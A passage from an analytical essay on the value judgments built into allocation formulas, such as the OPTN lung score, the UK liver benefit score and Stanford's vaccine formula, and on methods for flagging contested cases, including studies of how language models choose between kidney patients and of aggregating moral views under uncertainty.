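Twelve committee members voted to leave the score alone for now because the trend was already improving. Nine of them chose a 15% weight for efficiency with a new distance formula as the fallback if the board insisted on acting, and three abstained. In simulations, that option cut the typical organ's journey by about 100 nautical miles. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and the shortest candidates may have got slightly fewer transplants. Three days later the board adopted the fallback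 as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to its OPTN (2025) meeting summary.

The change in the distance formula matters more than the increase in weight from 10% to 15%, which shrank every other weight by only about one eighteenth. Under the old formula, a candidate whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one whose hospital was 400 nautical miles away. Under the new formula, the gap is 9 points.

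Suppose two candidates are alike except that one is 400 miles away and could expect to live three of the five years after a transplant, while the other is 1,000 miles away and could expect four. The old score put the more distant candidate ahead by 3.7 points, and the new one puts the nearer candidate ahead by 4.3. Nobody could work out from the published weights alone that the extra 600 miles used to count for as much as three months of expected survival and now count for nearly two years.

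The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026 and will lapse after 12 months unless the board makes them permanent. The public could comment from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026).

Kidneys and livers have no such score yet and are still allocated under older rules, which contain value choices of their own. In early 2025 the kidney committee published optimised weights and asked for comments (Temple, 2025, *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*). That July, HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a pause on all new continuous distribution work until the network had made real progress on organs being allocated out of turn. Board members discussed ending the pause in November 2025, but it seems to have still been in place in late 2026.

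### Letting a computer discard the bad rules

Committees can simulate only a few of the endless possible sets of weights. In the liver simulations mentioned earlier, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues got round this by comparing hundreds of rules on measures such as deaths and distance travelled. The group included members of the MIT team that later advised on lungs. Wang explains that the rules belonged to seven families. One rule ranked every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance, and varying the penalty produced further rules.

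A rule is dominated if some other rule does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The rules that no other rule dominates form the Pareto frontier. Anyone who cares only about the chosen measures can reject the dominated rules without deciding which measure matters most.

The earlier example with patient C, who matches B but has only 20 years ahead, illustrates this. For 100 pairs like A and B and 100 like A and C, there are four fixed ways to allocate the beds, two of which have already been compared.

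| Who gets the bed | Survivors | Years of life | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, and A over C | 170 | 1,900 | Yes |
| B over A, and A over C | 155 | 3,100 | Yes |
| B over A, and C over A | 140 | 3,400 | Yes |
| A over B, and C over A | 155 | 2,200 | No |

The second rule beats the last, as before, so the board can drop the last. Choosing among the other three requires a value judgment, but not an exact one. Moving from the first rule to the second gains 80 years for each life given up, while moving from the second to the third gains only 20. A board whose members value a life at 30, 50 and 70 years can therefore agree on the second rule without agreeing on a number.

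However, the frontier depends on what the researchers measure. A rule that is dominated on deaths and distance may still be the best one for short patients. If nobody measures access by height, the computer will discard that rule without anyone noticing.

In *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, a mathematical study of regions that merge their waiting lists, Okada (2026) shows how much one additional measure can matter. Merging wastes fewer organs, because an organ that suits no local patient may suit one elsewhere. But when regions differ, a rule that treats all patients equally can take so many organs from a region with many donors that its patients would have been better off with their own list. Okada's method searches for the best rule that leaves no region worse off than it would be with its own list, apart from a margin of error that can be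 made as small as desired.

This guarantee may be necessary to get regions to join. It also means that patients who live where more people donate keep an advantage, and accepting that is a moral position some people would reject. Computers can find the best rule under the guarantee, but people still have to decide whether to give it.

### Was the procedure fair?

If people can't agree on the weights, they may still agree on a fair way of choosing them. The best-known account of what that requires comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who were writing in the late 1990s about American health insurers that refused to pay for treatments. They called their standard "accountability for reasonableness", and it has four conditions:

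- *Publicity*: decisions and the reasons for them are open to everyone they affect.
- *Relevance*: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people looking for terms of cooperation would accept as relevant.
- *Revision and appeals*: people can challenge decisions, and the organisation can change them in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- *Enforcement*: somebody makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

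The original lung score does well on publicity. OPTN published the formulas, the simulations and the committee's reasoning, and built an online tool that let anyone change the weights and see how a sample list would be reordered. Doctors and patient groups worked through the exponential formulas, though few patients on the waiting list will have done so.

Relevance is harder to judge. Urgency, survival and biological disadvantage are plainly relevant to who should get a lung. Distance is relevant too, to the extent that longer journeys damage organs or waste surgeons' time. But a main reason for giving distance more weight in 2025 was to get the organisations that place organs to follow the list. Neeraj Sinha, commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, objected that this takes points from disadvantaged patients to fix an operational problem that other reforms could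 address directly. HRSA could reply that a ranking does patients little good if people ignore it. That reply is fair if the change gets organisations to follow the list, but the committee had seen no clear evidence that it would.

OPTN can revise the score and has done so twice. Doctors can also ask a review board for an exception for an individual patient. But OPTN used this flexibility badly in the emergency change. It began ranking candidates by the new weights 13 days before it opened them for comment. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reports that an international society of heart and lung specialists criticised both the emergency procedure and the lack of evidence. Defenders can point to the 12-month limit, which forces OPTN's board to reconsider the question.

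Enforcement is the weakest of the four. Federal regulations require the OPTN to review its policies and check compliance, and HRSA does intervene. Even so, about 15% of lungs went to someone out of turn in 2024, so the negotiated weights did not decide who received them.

Daniels and Sabin's conditions help explain why the same score had more legitimacy in 2023 than after the emergency vote, even for someone who thinks 15% is a better weight for distance. The conditions can't show that 25% was the right weight for urgency.

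### A five-year horizon for livers

People may not notice the value judgments in a formula even when it is published. In 2018 the United Kingdom began offering most livers from brain-dead donors by a Transplant Benefit Score. For each patient on the list, a computer predicts survival with the liver on offer and survival without it, then subtracts the second from the first. The patient with the biggest difference comes first. The calculation stops at five years, so it ignores anything a patient would gain after that, even though the score sounds like a neutral measure of medical benefit.

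The choice of horizon can change whether patient A or patient B comes first. Over their whole remaining lives, A gains 6 expected years from the bed and B gains 18. If the rule counts only the first five years, and assuming that anyone who survives lives at least that long, A gains 0.60 × 5 = 3 years and B gains 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, so A comes first. A still comes first with a ten-year horizon, by 6 years to 4.5. B comes first only when the horizon is longer than 13 years and four months.

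The cut-off also disadvantages people whose disease progresses slowly. A 30-year-old who would probably live for five years without a transplant but die in the sixth gains almost nothing by this measure, even though a new liver might give them decades.

The public learned of the problem from patients and their doctors. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on a young woman's long wait for a liver, and Palak Trivedi, a specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority however ill they were. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, who study the failures of predictive algorithms, traced the disadvantage to the five-year limit. The limit had never been secret, but most people had not realized that it determined how much a young person's future counted.

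A short horizon makes statistical sense because predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. Elisa Allen and colleagues, some of whom worked for the national transplant service, also reported in 2024 that deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly since the scheme began. But a rule can save more people overall while ranking young patients near the bottom, and whether that is acceptable is the kind of question that A and B raise.

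The American lung score also counts survival only up to five years. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who are both sure to survive that long get the same points for outcomes, and the extra points for youth go only to people who joined the list before they turned 18. Yet two transplant doctors at Tampa General Hospital, commenting on the 2026 weights, complained that the five-year prediction already puts older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage. They consider five years too long, though it is too short from a young liver patient's point of view. Any length favors some patients over others, so a committee has to choose one for moral as well as statistical reasons.

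### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford's hospitals made a cruder mistake in December 2020, when the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived. They used a formula to decide which staff should get the first round of about 5,000 doses. The resulting list included some senior staff who were working from home but only seven of more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in specialist training who were treating many of the COVID-19 patients.

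*MIT Technology Review* obtained a slide describing the formula. Staff got points for their age, job and place in California's vaccine guidelines. Points rose steadily with age, with a bonus for people over 65 or under 25. Most residents are between those ages, so they did not qualify for the bonus. The job points depended on how common COVID-19 had been in a person's role and department. Residents move between departments, so they had no fixed department to enter, and ProPublica reported that they received fewer points as a result.

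The formula contained two hidden value choices. One was to measure risk by past infections among staff, which counted a doctor infected by a patient the same as an office worker infected at home. The other was to treat a blank department field as low risk. A formula needs a number for every blank, and using zero amounted to judging that doctors who move between wards are safer than those who stay on one, though probably nobody at Stanford believed this.

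The residents found out when they saw who was on the list, and they protested in the hospital on 18 December. Managers first blamed the algorithm, then apologised and promised to vaccinate the residents quickly. Blaming the algorithm made little sense, since it was a simple sum whose inputs people had chosen. Anyone who had run it on the staff list and counted the results by job would have found the problem in minutes.

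That check would have helped less with the liver score. A count by age would have shown young patients doing badly, but somebody would still have had to decide whether this was a fault or an acceptable result of saving more lives. At Stanford, by contrast, almost everyone agreed that doctors treating infected patients should come early, but the formula failed to do what its own designers wanted.

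### Unforeseen cases and near-ties

Even the designers of a carefully tested rule will not anticipate every case. Soon after the lung score began, according to Sinha, transplants for people with blood type O fell sharply. The old system had given priority to candidates with the donor's blood type. The new one dropped this priority, and the simulations had underestimated the effect. Type O patients can receive only type O lungs, but patients with any blood type can receive those lungs, so type O patients lost out to candidates who had other options. OPTN raised their points in September 2023. The 2026 change then reversed a little of that increase, and Sinha notes that nobody has published an analysis of the combined effect.

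The score may also rank a patient with several uncommon problems lower than the committee would have wanted, even though the committee chose every weight. This happens because the score adds points for each disadvantage, while the disadvantages themselves multiply. Suppose half of all donors are the right size for a patient and half have a suitable blood type. If size and blood type are unrelated, only a quarter of donors will suit on both counts. An analyst from the national transplant registry raised this problem at the November 2025 meeting and pointed out that it affects women most, because they are shorter on average.

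Sometimes the case did not exist when people wrote the rule. The current lung policy has a separate entry for lungs scarred by COVID-19, which nobody could have included before 2020. Until a committee adds an entry for a new disease, the computer will still score patients who have it to two decimal places, using the closest existing category.

Those decimal places also create a problem with near-ties. In the lung score, a tenth of a point is worth about eight days of expected survival over five years. No model can predict one patient's survival that precisely, yet a tenth of a point can decide who gets the first offer. In response to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), one commenter asked the designers to consider whether small differences in score are meaningful and whether to group candidates into categories instead.

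A lottery or a reviewer could then choose within each group. But two patients on either side of a group's boundary may be as similar as any two inside it. The lung score still has one such boundary. Someone who joins the list the day before their 18th birthday gets 18.89 points for being a child, while someone who joins on their birthday gets none.

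## Detecting which cases are contested

If people are to decide the contested cases and software the rest, something first has to identify which cases are contested. The gap between two patients' scores is an unreliable guide, because its size depends on the disputed weights. A narrow gap might suggest a difficult choice, but a rule can also put one patient well ahead in a contested case.

One possible rule gives weight *w* to survival gain and weight 1 − *w* to expected life-years, divided by 40 to put both measures on a similar scale. A gains 0.60 in survival and 6 years, so A scores 0.60*w* + 0.15(1 − *w*) = 0.15 + 0.45*w*. B gains 0.45 in survival and 18 years, so B scores 0.45*w* + 0.45(1 − *w*) = 0.45, whatever the weight.

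A wins by 0.555 to 0.45 with a weight of 0.9, but B wins by 0.45 to 0.375 with a weight of 0.5. A hospital using only one of these weights would see a clear winner and no sign of a dispute.

### What a single score leaves out

Wang calls this the identification problem. As Goodman also argued, scores can only rank two options or tie them, so the output cannot show that a choice is hard. Wang adds that two measures an engineer might try next don't work either.

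One is Pareto optimality, the test behind the frontier of organ rules. An option passes if no other option dominates it. A and B both pass, but so would A and a patient D with a survival gain of 0.59 and 40 years ahead. Few people would find that choice hard, because D would gain 23.6 years to A's 6, while A would lead on survival by only one percentage point. Pareto optimality also doesn't separate hard choices from exact ties. Someone certain that a life is worth 80 years would be indifferent between A and B, yet both would still be Pareto optimal.

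The other measure is entropy, which describes how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the options. A model that gives A and B 50% each has the highest entropy possible for two options, and one that gives them 10% and 90% has about half as much. High entropy may mean that the choice is hard, that the patients are almost identical, or that the model had too little data. Low entropy doesn't reliably mean that the choice is easy either, because a model trained on the records of a hospital that always chose younger patients would put nearly all its probability on B.

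Wang also considers training a model on choices that people have labelled as hard. This could work in theory, but Wang doubts it would in practice. Records of past choices don't show whether a person preferred the option they took, picked it arbitrarily or talked themselves into it. Most people don't distinguish a hard choice from a tie, and the few experts who do are not representative.

This objection matters less to a hospital than to Wang, who wants to identify cases that would remain hard even if everyone knew the facts and agreed about values. A hospital only needs to know whether defensible views favour different patients, for whatever reason.

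### Several sets of weights

Wang's remedy starts from an idea of the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to members of a jury. Wang replaces the jurors with scoring rules, and the procedure would run like this:

1. Choose several sets of weights, each of which a reasonable person could defend.
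2. Score both patients with every set.
3. If every set puts the same patient first, recommend that patient.
4. If every set gives an exact tie, treat the patients as equal.
5. If the sets disagree, raise a flag, meaning a signal that a person should decide.

Computer scientists often combine models this way, but they usually use the majority's answer because they want the best one. Wang requires unanimity because the aim is to find disagreement.

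A beats B only if *w* is above 2/3, the point at which one life counts as much as 80 years. Whether the system flags the pair therefore depends on which weights count as permissible.

| Permissible weight on survival gain | Years that count as much as one life | A's score | B's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40 to 360 | 0.375 to 0.555 | 0.45 | Flag |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 17 to 60 | 0.285 to 0.42 | 0.45 | No flag, and B gets the bed |

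A trivial change in a patient's prospects shouldn't remove the flag. Suppose B's chance of surviving with the bed rises from 50% to 52%. B then scores 0.47, and A needs a weight above 0.71 to win. That weight is within the range from 0.5 to 0.9, so the flag stays. The flag would be removed only if B's chance rose to about 61%, where B wins under every weight in that range, or fell to about 42%, where A does.

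The method also handles the slightly improved patient A+, a case where treating close scores as ties failed. A+ beats A under every weight, so the method doesn't flag that pair, but it still flags A+ and B.

Wang expects the method to be slower and more expensive than a single rule. That may be true of large learned models, but a simple scoring rule needs very little extra computation. A's lead over B changes linearly with the weight, so the computer only has to check the two ends of the range. The bigger problem is that Wang offers the method as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it.

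Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose other checks, beginning with whether better measurement would remove the conflict, as it would if B's chance with the bed turned out to be 70%. If new tests confirmed 50%, the conflict would be one of values, and Hughes and Nguyen would settle it with an explicit policy. This step is a useful addition to Wang's method because it keeps reviewers from debating ethics when another blood test could resolve the conflict.

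They also suggest treating a conflict as incommensurable when small changes to the weights alter the choice. That test depends too much on the starting weight. A hospital with an official weight of 0.65 would flag the choice between A and B, because raising the weight to 0.67 reverses it, but a hospital with a weight of 0.9 would not, even though the patients and the moral dispute are the same. Their benchmark checks whether a system follows their procedure, and they leave comparison with human judgments to future work.

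### Who sets the range?

Wang's method requires choosing a range of weights instead of a single weight, and that is still a value choice. Changing the range from 0.5–0.9 to 0.3–0.6 turns a case for human review into an automatic decision for B, and Wang doesn't say who should have the authority to make that change.

The widest and narrowest ranges are easy to rule out. A range from 0 to 1 would flag every pair in which one patient leads on survival gain and the other on life-years, including A and D, so it has the same problem as Pareto optimality. Using a range with almost no width is effectively the same as using a single rule.

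Between those extremes, a hospital could ask its board. The three members who valued a life at 30, 50 and 70 years would set *w* at 0.43, 0.56 and 0.64. All three weights favour B, so the system would give B the bed without flagging the pair. If a fourth member valued a life at 100 years, which means a weight of 0.71, the system would flag the pair, so one person could send a whole class of cases to review. The hospital could require only nine in ten members to agree, but it would then be treating a view as indefensible because few people hold it.

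A system could also detect contested cases by comparing past and current policy. The old and new American lung scores rank the candidate 400 miles away and the one 1,000 miles away differently, so a system that ran both would flag that pair. The same board approved both scores, which gives each some official standing, but this method leaves out any view that was never adopted as policy.

Surveys would include the public's views, but some answers would come from prejudice or a misread question. I would trust a board to set the range only after it had seen such a survey. The board should publish the range in years per life, because few people could say whether 0.9 is a reasonable weight, and a board that saw its upper limit written as 360 years might well reconsider it.

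### What people mean when they toss a coin

A hospital could also flag the kinds of cases where people hesitate, but it would have to know what hesitation means. Researchers who collect preferences often assume that people who won't choose see the options as nearly equal, and that each abstention is therefore worth half a vote for each option. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this with 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to toss a coin.

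The second group chose the coin for 275 of its 930 answers (30%), the more popular patient for 581, and the less popular one for 74. Splitting the coin tosses equally would give the less popular patients 23% of the total, but they got only 17% in the group that had to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who chose the coin would have picked the less popular patient only about 29% of the time without that option. This suggests that many of them were probably leaning one way.

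In one kind of case, two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most people who were allowed to toss a coin did so. They apparently noticed the difference but thought it too small to decide who got a kidney.

McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations into mathematical models. Each model assumes that a person assigns a value *u* to each patient and has a personal threshold λ. The model then scores each possible answer.

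| The person hesitates when | Score for choosing X over Y | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are close in value | *u*(X) − *u*(Y) | λ |
| The patients are far apart in value | *u*(X) − *u*(Y) | 2 × the gap in value − λ |
| Neither patient has a strong claim | *u*(X) | λ |
| Both patients have strong claims | *u*(X) | 2 × the lower of the two values − λ |
| Neither patient wins on every feature | X's smallest advantage on any feature | λ |

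The probability of an answer is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the three scores. Suppose someone hesitates over patients who are close in value and has a threshold of 1. If X and Y are equally valued, the scores are 0 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for a coin toss, so the chance that they choose a coin toss is 58%. If X is worth 2 more than Y, the scores become 2, −2 and 1, and the chance falls to 27%.

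The researchers then gave 132 other people 40 random pairs of patients each and fitted the models to the 106 who had used the coin at least once. The model in which people hesitate when two patients are close in value fitted 29 people best, and the one in which they hesitate when both patients have strong claims fitted 22 best. The more surprising model, in which people hesitate when patients are far apart, fitted 11 best, and the model based on two weak claims fitted 8 best. A neural network fitted another 30 people best but did not explain their choices.

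The model in which people hesitate unless one patient wins on every feature was not the best fit for anyone's answers. This is a problem for using hesitation to flag contested cases, because that model comes closest to describing one. The result isn't conclusive, since the team fitted each model to only 20 answers per person and tried only one way of representing conflict. More fundamentally, hesitation can miss contested cases, because two doctors can each be certain which of two patients to choose and still disagree.

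### Language models that rarely hesitate

A hospital could try to detect contested cases with a large language model. It could describe the same case to the model many times and flag the case if the answers varied, or give the model the option of a coin flip and flag the case if the model chose it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both methods from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

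The study used 14 pairs of patients that people had judged in earlier research. In nine pairs the patients differed in only one of age, drinking and number of dependants, and in the other five they differed in more than one. Each model judged every pair 60 times. Among people, 17.31% of answers went against the majority choice. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

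These percentages measure how much each model's answers varied, not how often they agreed with people's. The case-by-case results imply that the researchers compared each model with its own usual answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's figure was only 6.19%, even though it usually chose patients with fewer dependants, the opposite of what most people did.

Dickerson and colleagues argue that real users would put their questions to a single model repeatedly, so the spread of its answers over 60 runs is the right thing to compare with the spread among many different people. The comparison may seem unfair, since one person who answered 60 times might be just as consistent as the model. But their argument is good enough for flagging, because variation between answers can't mark the contested cases if the answers hardly vary.

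Other tests suggest that the models vary so little because they follow one attribute regardless of the others, instead of weighing them against each other. With patients who differed in age, drinking and health, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. The 289 people in the comparison also usually favoured the younger patient, but could switch to the older one when the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

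The team also used cases that earlier researchers had designed either to be clear or to divide opinion. In the clear cases, where typically more than 90% of people agreed, the models gave the same answer as the majority. In several of the divisive cases, most models favoured the patient most people had not chosen. A hospital that tested a model only on clear cases would therefore learn little about how the model handles contested ones.

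Adding a coin-flip option to the 14 pairs made little difference. The models seldom chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most, did this far less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" didn't help either.

According to *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State University press release (Fetzer, 2026), the people in these comparisons were participants in earlier studies and had "no specified medical training", although some press reports described them as doctors. So the results show how models differ from those participants, and doctors may hesitate over other things.

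The researchers trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions from the 132 people in the earlier coin study, holding back each person's last ten answers as a test. Qwen-3-14B improved the most, from predicting 45% of those answers correctly to 66%, which was about as accurate as a simple neural network. None of the four models had chosen the coin before training, and all did so afterwards. But in over 60% of the cases where they chose the coin, the person had picked a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

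The test was harsh because the prompts described the patients but not the person answering, so a model could be right that a case divides people and still be wrong about that person's answer. Even so, the trained models' predictions would be poor flags for contested cases. They were right less than 40% of the time, and flags placed at random would have been right about 30% of the time if people tossed a coin about as often here as in the 15-question study, where the rate was 30%.

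### Newer models that toss the coin too readily

Newer versions have replaced the models in that study, and later models behave quite differently. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, in 19 configurations. In its kidney cases, one patient had harmed their own health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs but had since stopped, and the other had no such history. The model could choose either patient or a random draw.

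In an earlier study, 67.6% of people chose the patient without the harmful habit, 3.2% chose the other patient, and most of the rest chose the draw. Most of the models chose the draw nearly every time. Configurations that reason at length before answering picked the patient without the habit in 9.4% of cases, compared with 24.7% for the other configurations.

When the models chose a lottery, they were probably applying a firm principle that many people reject, rather than hesitating. They rated deciding by past behaviour 5.6 on a seven-point scale of unfairness, while people rated it 3.9. In their written reasoning, they usually acknowledged that the patient was responsible but set this aside for the sake of equal treatment. A hospital that treated the choice of a lottery as a sign that a case is contested would learn only that the model favours lotteries in such cases, not that people disagree.

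Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to the cases. Their patients were identical except for one feature that the models did not act on, whereas the earlier pairs differed in age or dependants. They tried several wordings of the random option, including a coin toss, and got the same result. But Llama-4-Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit and never chose the random option. If a hospital flags contested cases by how often a model chooses at random, changing its software could completely change which cases are flagged.

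A hospital might do better to ask a model how difficult the choice is. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu did this with four models in *Crocodile Tears* in April 2025, running the test 15 times on each. On average, the models rated the difficulty of choosing between two important moral values, such as workers' safety and a cleaner environment, at 4.69, and of choosing between a moral value and money at 2.30. The ratings therefore separated moral conflicts from clear cases, but choices with no moral side, such as higher pay against a shorter commute, were rated higher still, at 4.93.

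The models' choices didn't match their ratings. In the moral conflicts, they picked the same side in 52 of 60 trials, which is why Hubbard and colleagues accuse them of shedding crocodile tears. This makes the ratings more useful than the choices for flagging contested cases, but not necessarily reliable. A high rating could also mean that two patients are nearly identical, and the study used only a handful of scenarios.

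### Confidence and disagreement

Many automated systems already pass cases to people when the software's predictions are uncertain. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes models that predict whether a donor kidney will be accepted within the first 100 places on the offer list, and measures how uncertain those predictions are. This uncertainty is factual, and is separate from the question of who should have priority.

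The clearest evidence that a model's confidence does not always track moral agreement among people comes from another field. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) studied a cheap commercial model that judges whether online comments are toxic, using 142,658 comments, each with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. If the model's confidence were a good way to flag contested cases, it would be lowest where the raters split most evenly.

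The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was −0.04. The model's uncertainty scored 0.46 at picking out the most disputed comments, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For one sarcastic insult, the model gave a 96% chance of being toxic, but only 59% of raters thought it was. Yadav warns that a model can be more confident where people disagree more, but figures this close to zero and 0.5 are better read as showing almost no relationship.

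Asking several narrower questions worked better, but only when the questions matched what people disagreed about. The model also estimated whether each comment was obscene, threatening, insulting and so on, and Yadav measured how uncertain these estimates were across six such questions. That measure scored 0.75. Three questions about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets scored only 0.52 on the same comments, and the original six also fell to 0.52 on a separate hate speech dataset.

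This resembles Wang's method, which also replaces one verdict with several. For hospital beds, it suggests asking separately who gains most, who is worst off and who has waited longest, instead of asking a model for one overall confidence figure. It also suggests that questions that work for beds might fail for organs. Neither suggestion has been shown to hold for allocation decisions, where the cases and the reasons for disagreement are different.

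Low confidence can still be a useful signal. In a smaller comparison, specialist toxicity models trained on the same collection of comments were less confident where people disagreed, with scores of 0.70 to 0.77. When Yadav counted the losses from wrong decisions, sending the cheap model's least confident cases to people reduced those losses, while sending the most disputed cases did little better than sending cases at random. A hospital therefore needs separate flags for doubtful estimates and disputed values, because each calls for a different response from the reviewer.

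### False flags and missed flags

Wang's method can flag a clear case by mistake, which sends it to a reviewer, or miss a contested one, which the software then decides.

Some false flags come from conflicts too small to matter. Suppose patient E has a survival gain of 0.61, one point more than A, and an expected gain of about 5.5 years, compared with A's 6. E wins if the weight is above 0.56 and A wins below that, so a range from 0.5 to 0.9 flags the pair. Hughes and Nguyen would avoid this by requiring a minimum difference on both measures. With minimums of 2 percentage points and one year, E and A would get no flag, while A and B, who are 15 points and 12 years apart, still would. Choosing these minimums is also a value judgment.

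An error in a prediction can hide a conflict. With permissible weights from 0.3 to 0.6, the system gives B the bed without flagging the pair. But if B's true chance of surviving with the bed were 46% instead of 50%, B would score 0.41 and A would win at a weight of 0.6. Four percentage points is a small error for a prediction about one very sick patient. The system could guard against such errors by repeating the test at both ends of the prediction's margin of error and flagging the pair if either run produced a disagreement.

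The system misses other conflicts however accurate its predictions are, because its rule leaves out a consideration. No weighting of survival gain and life-years can represent the fact that A arrived first, or the view, common among the surveyed bioethicists, that both patients deserve an equal chance. Adding a "juror" that always votes for a lottery wouldn't help, because it would dissent from every recommendation and the system would flag every case. A juror that votes for a lottery only when prognoses are similar would be more useful, but the hospital would have to define "similar".

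False flags are also easier to notice than missed ones. Reviewers see every false flag and will complain about the staff time it takes, but a case that the system wrongly failed to flag looks like any other automatic decision. A hospital that adjusts its range only in response to complaints will therefore tend to narrow it. To find the missed flags, it would have to show a panel a sample of past cases, including ones the system had not flagged, and count how often the members disagreed.

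## Combining competing moral evaluations into one recommendation

When a hospital knows the choice between A and B is contested, it can have the system combine the competing evaluations into one recommendation instead of sending the choice to a reviewer. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed several ways to do this. Most start from credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1.

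Suppose the hospital's board has a credence of 0.6 in the principle of saving the most lives and 0.4 in the principle of saving the most life-years. The same numbers could describe a board whose members are each certain of one principle but split 60 to 40 between the two, and the arithmetic below is the same in both cases.

### Following the most credible view

The simplest method, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the moral view with the highest credence. The board has more confidence in saving the most lives, so A gets the bed. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to compare lives with years of life.

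However, the answer depends on how the board counts views. Suppose it notices that "most lives" covers two views, one that counts patients who leave hospital alive and one that counts patients still alive a year later. It has a credence of 0.3 in each, and both favour A. The life-years view, at 0.4, now has the highest credence, so B gets the bed, although the board hasn't changed its mind about anything relevant to choosing between A and B.

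MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, think the difficulty of deciding what counts as one view is reason enough to reject the method of following the view you are most confident in. Its defenders, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, reply that two views count as one if you are certain you will never face a case where they disagree. But most people's favourite view then splits into many versions, each held with little confidence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 98% confident that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people, but is unsure of the exact formula. If that confidence is spread over 98 formulas at 1% each, the person has to follow a rival view in which they have only 2% confidence.

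One fix is to choose the option most likely to be right, adding up the board's confidence in every view that favors it. A then wins with 0.6 however finely the board divides its views. But this method doesn't account for how much is at stake. Patient D, from the earlier example, would gain 17.6 more expected years than A, yet the board would have to choose A because it is 60% confident in a view on which A is ahead by one percentage point.

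### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues prefer a method that takes account of the stakes. Each view gives every option a score for how choiceworthy it is, meaning how strong the moral reasons for it are. The system multiplies each score by the credence in that view, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

expected choiceworthiness of *x* = credence in view 1 × score of *x* on view 1 + credence in view 2 × score of *x* on view 2, and so on.

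The scales from the previous section are adequate for A and B. A patient's score is survival gain under one view and expected life-years divided by 40 under the other.

- A: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.42
- B: 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.45

B gets the bed, even though the board has more confidence in the view that favours A. On these scales, B's lead in life-years (0.30) is twice A's lead in survival (0.15), which outweighs the board's lower confidence in the life-years view.

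The main argument for this method is that people already treat factual uncertainty this way. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken. A board may be similarly unsure whether it distrusts the forecast of B's 40 years or doubts that distant years should count in full.

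The method can also recommend a compromise. Suppose credence is split equally between two moral views. Option A is permissible on the first view and extremely wrong on the second, option B is the reverse, and option C is slightly wrong on both. Option C seems like the sensible choice, although it is not the best option on either view.

The main objection is that the views need a common scale, and no one knows how to find it. The division by 40 was only for convenience. Dividing by 80 instead gives A 0.39 and B 0.36, so A gets the bed. The recommendation changes when the divisor is 53⅓, and no one on the board could explain why that number would matter morally. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warns in its guide *Metanormative Methods* that when views lack a common scale, the recommendation may be "a mere artifact of differences in scale".

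A related worry is fanaticism, where a view that hardly anyone believes decides the recommendation because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Suppose the board gives a credence of 0.01 to a view on which passing over the patient who arrived first is as bad as losing four lives, and reduces its other credences slightly so that the total stays at 1. That is enough to move A ahead of B and give A the bed.

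### Giving each view an equal say

If there is no true common scale, the hospital could rescale the views so that each has the same influence for a given credence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option on each view as equally good and the worst as equally bad. Each score becomes (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score), so with two patients, the patient ranked higher on each view scores 1 and the other scores 0. Weighted by credence, A's total is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so A gets the bed again.

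MacAskill and colleagues agree with the aim but argue that equalising the ranges doesn't achieve it. They imagine someone with a 1% credence in a view that classes every act as either forbidden or permitted, and forbids lying, and a 99% credence in a view whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. Equalising the ranges makes a lie as bad as that outcome, so this person may not lie to a murderer at the door even to save their family.

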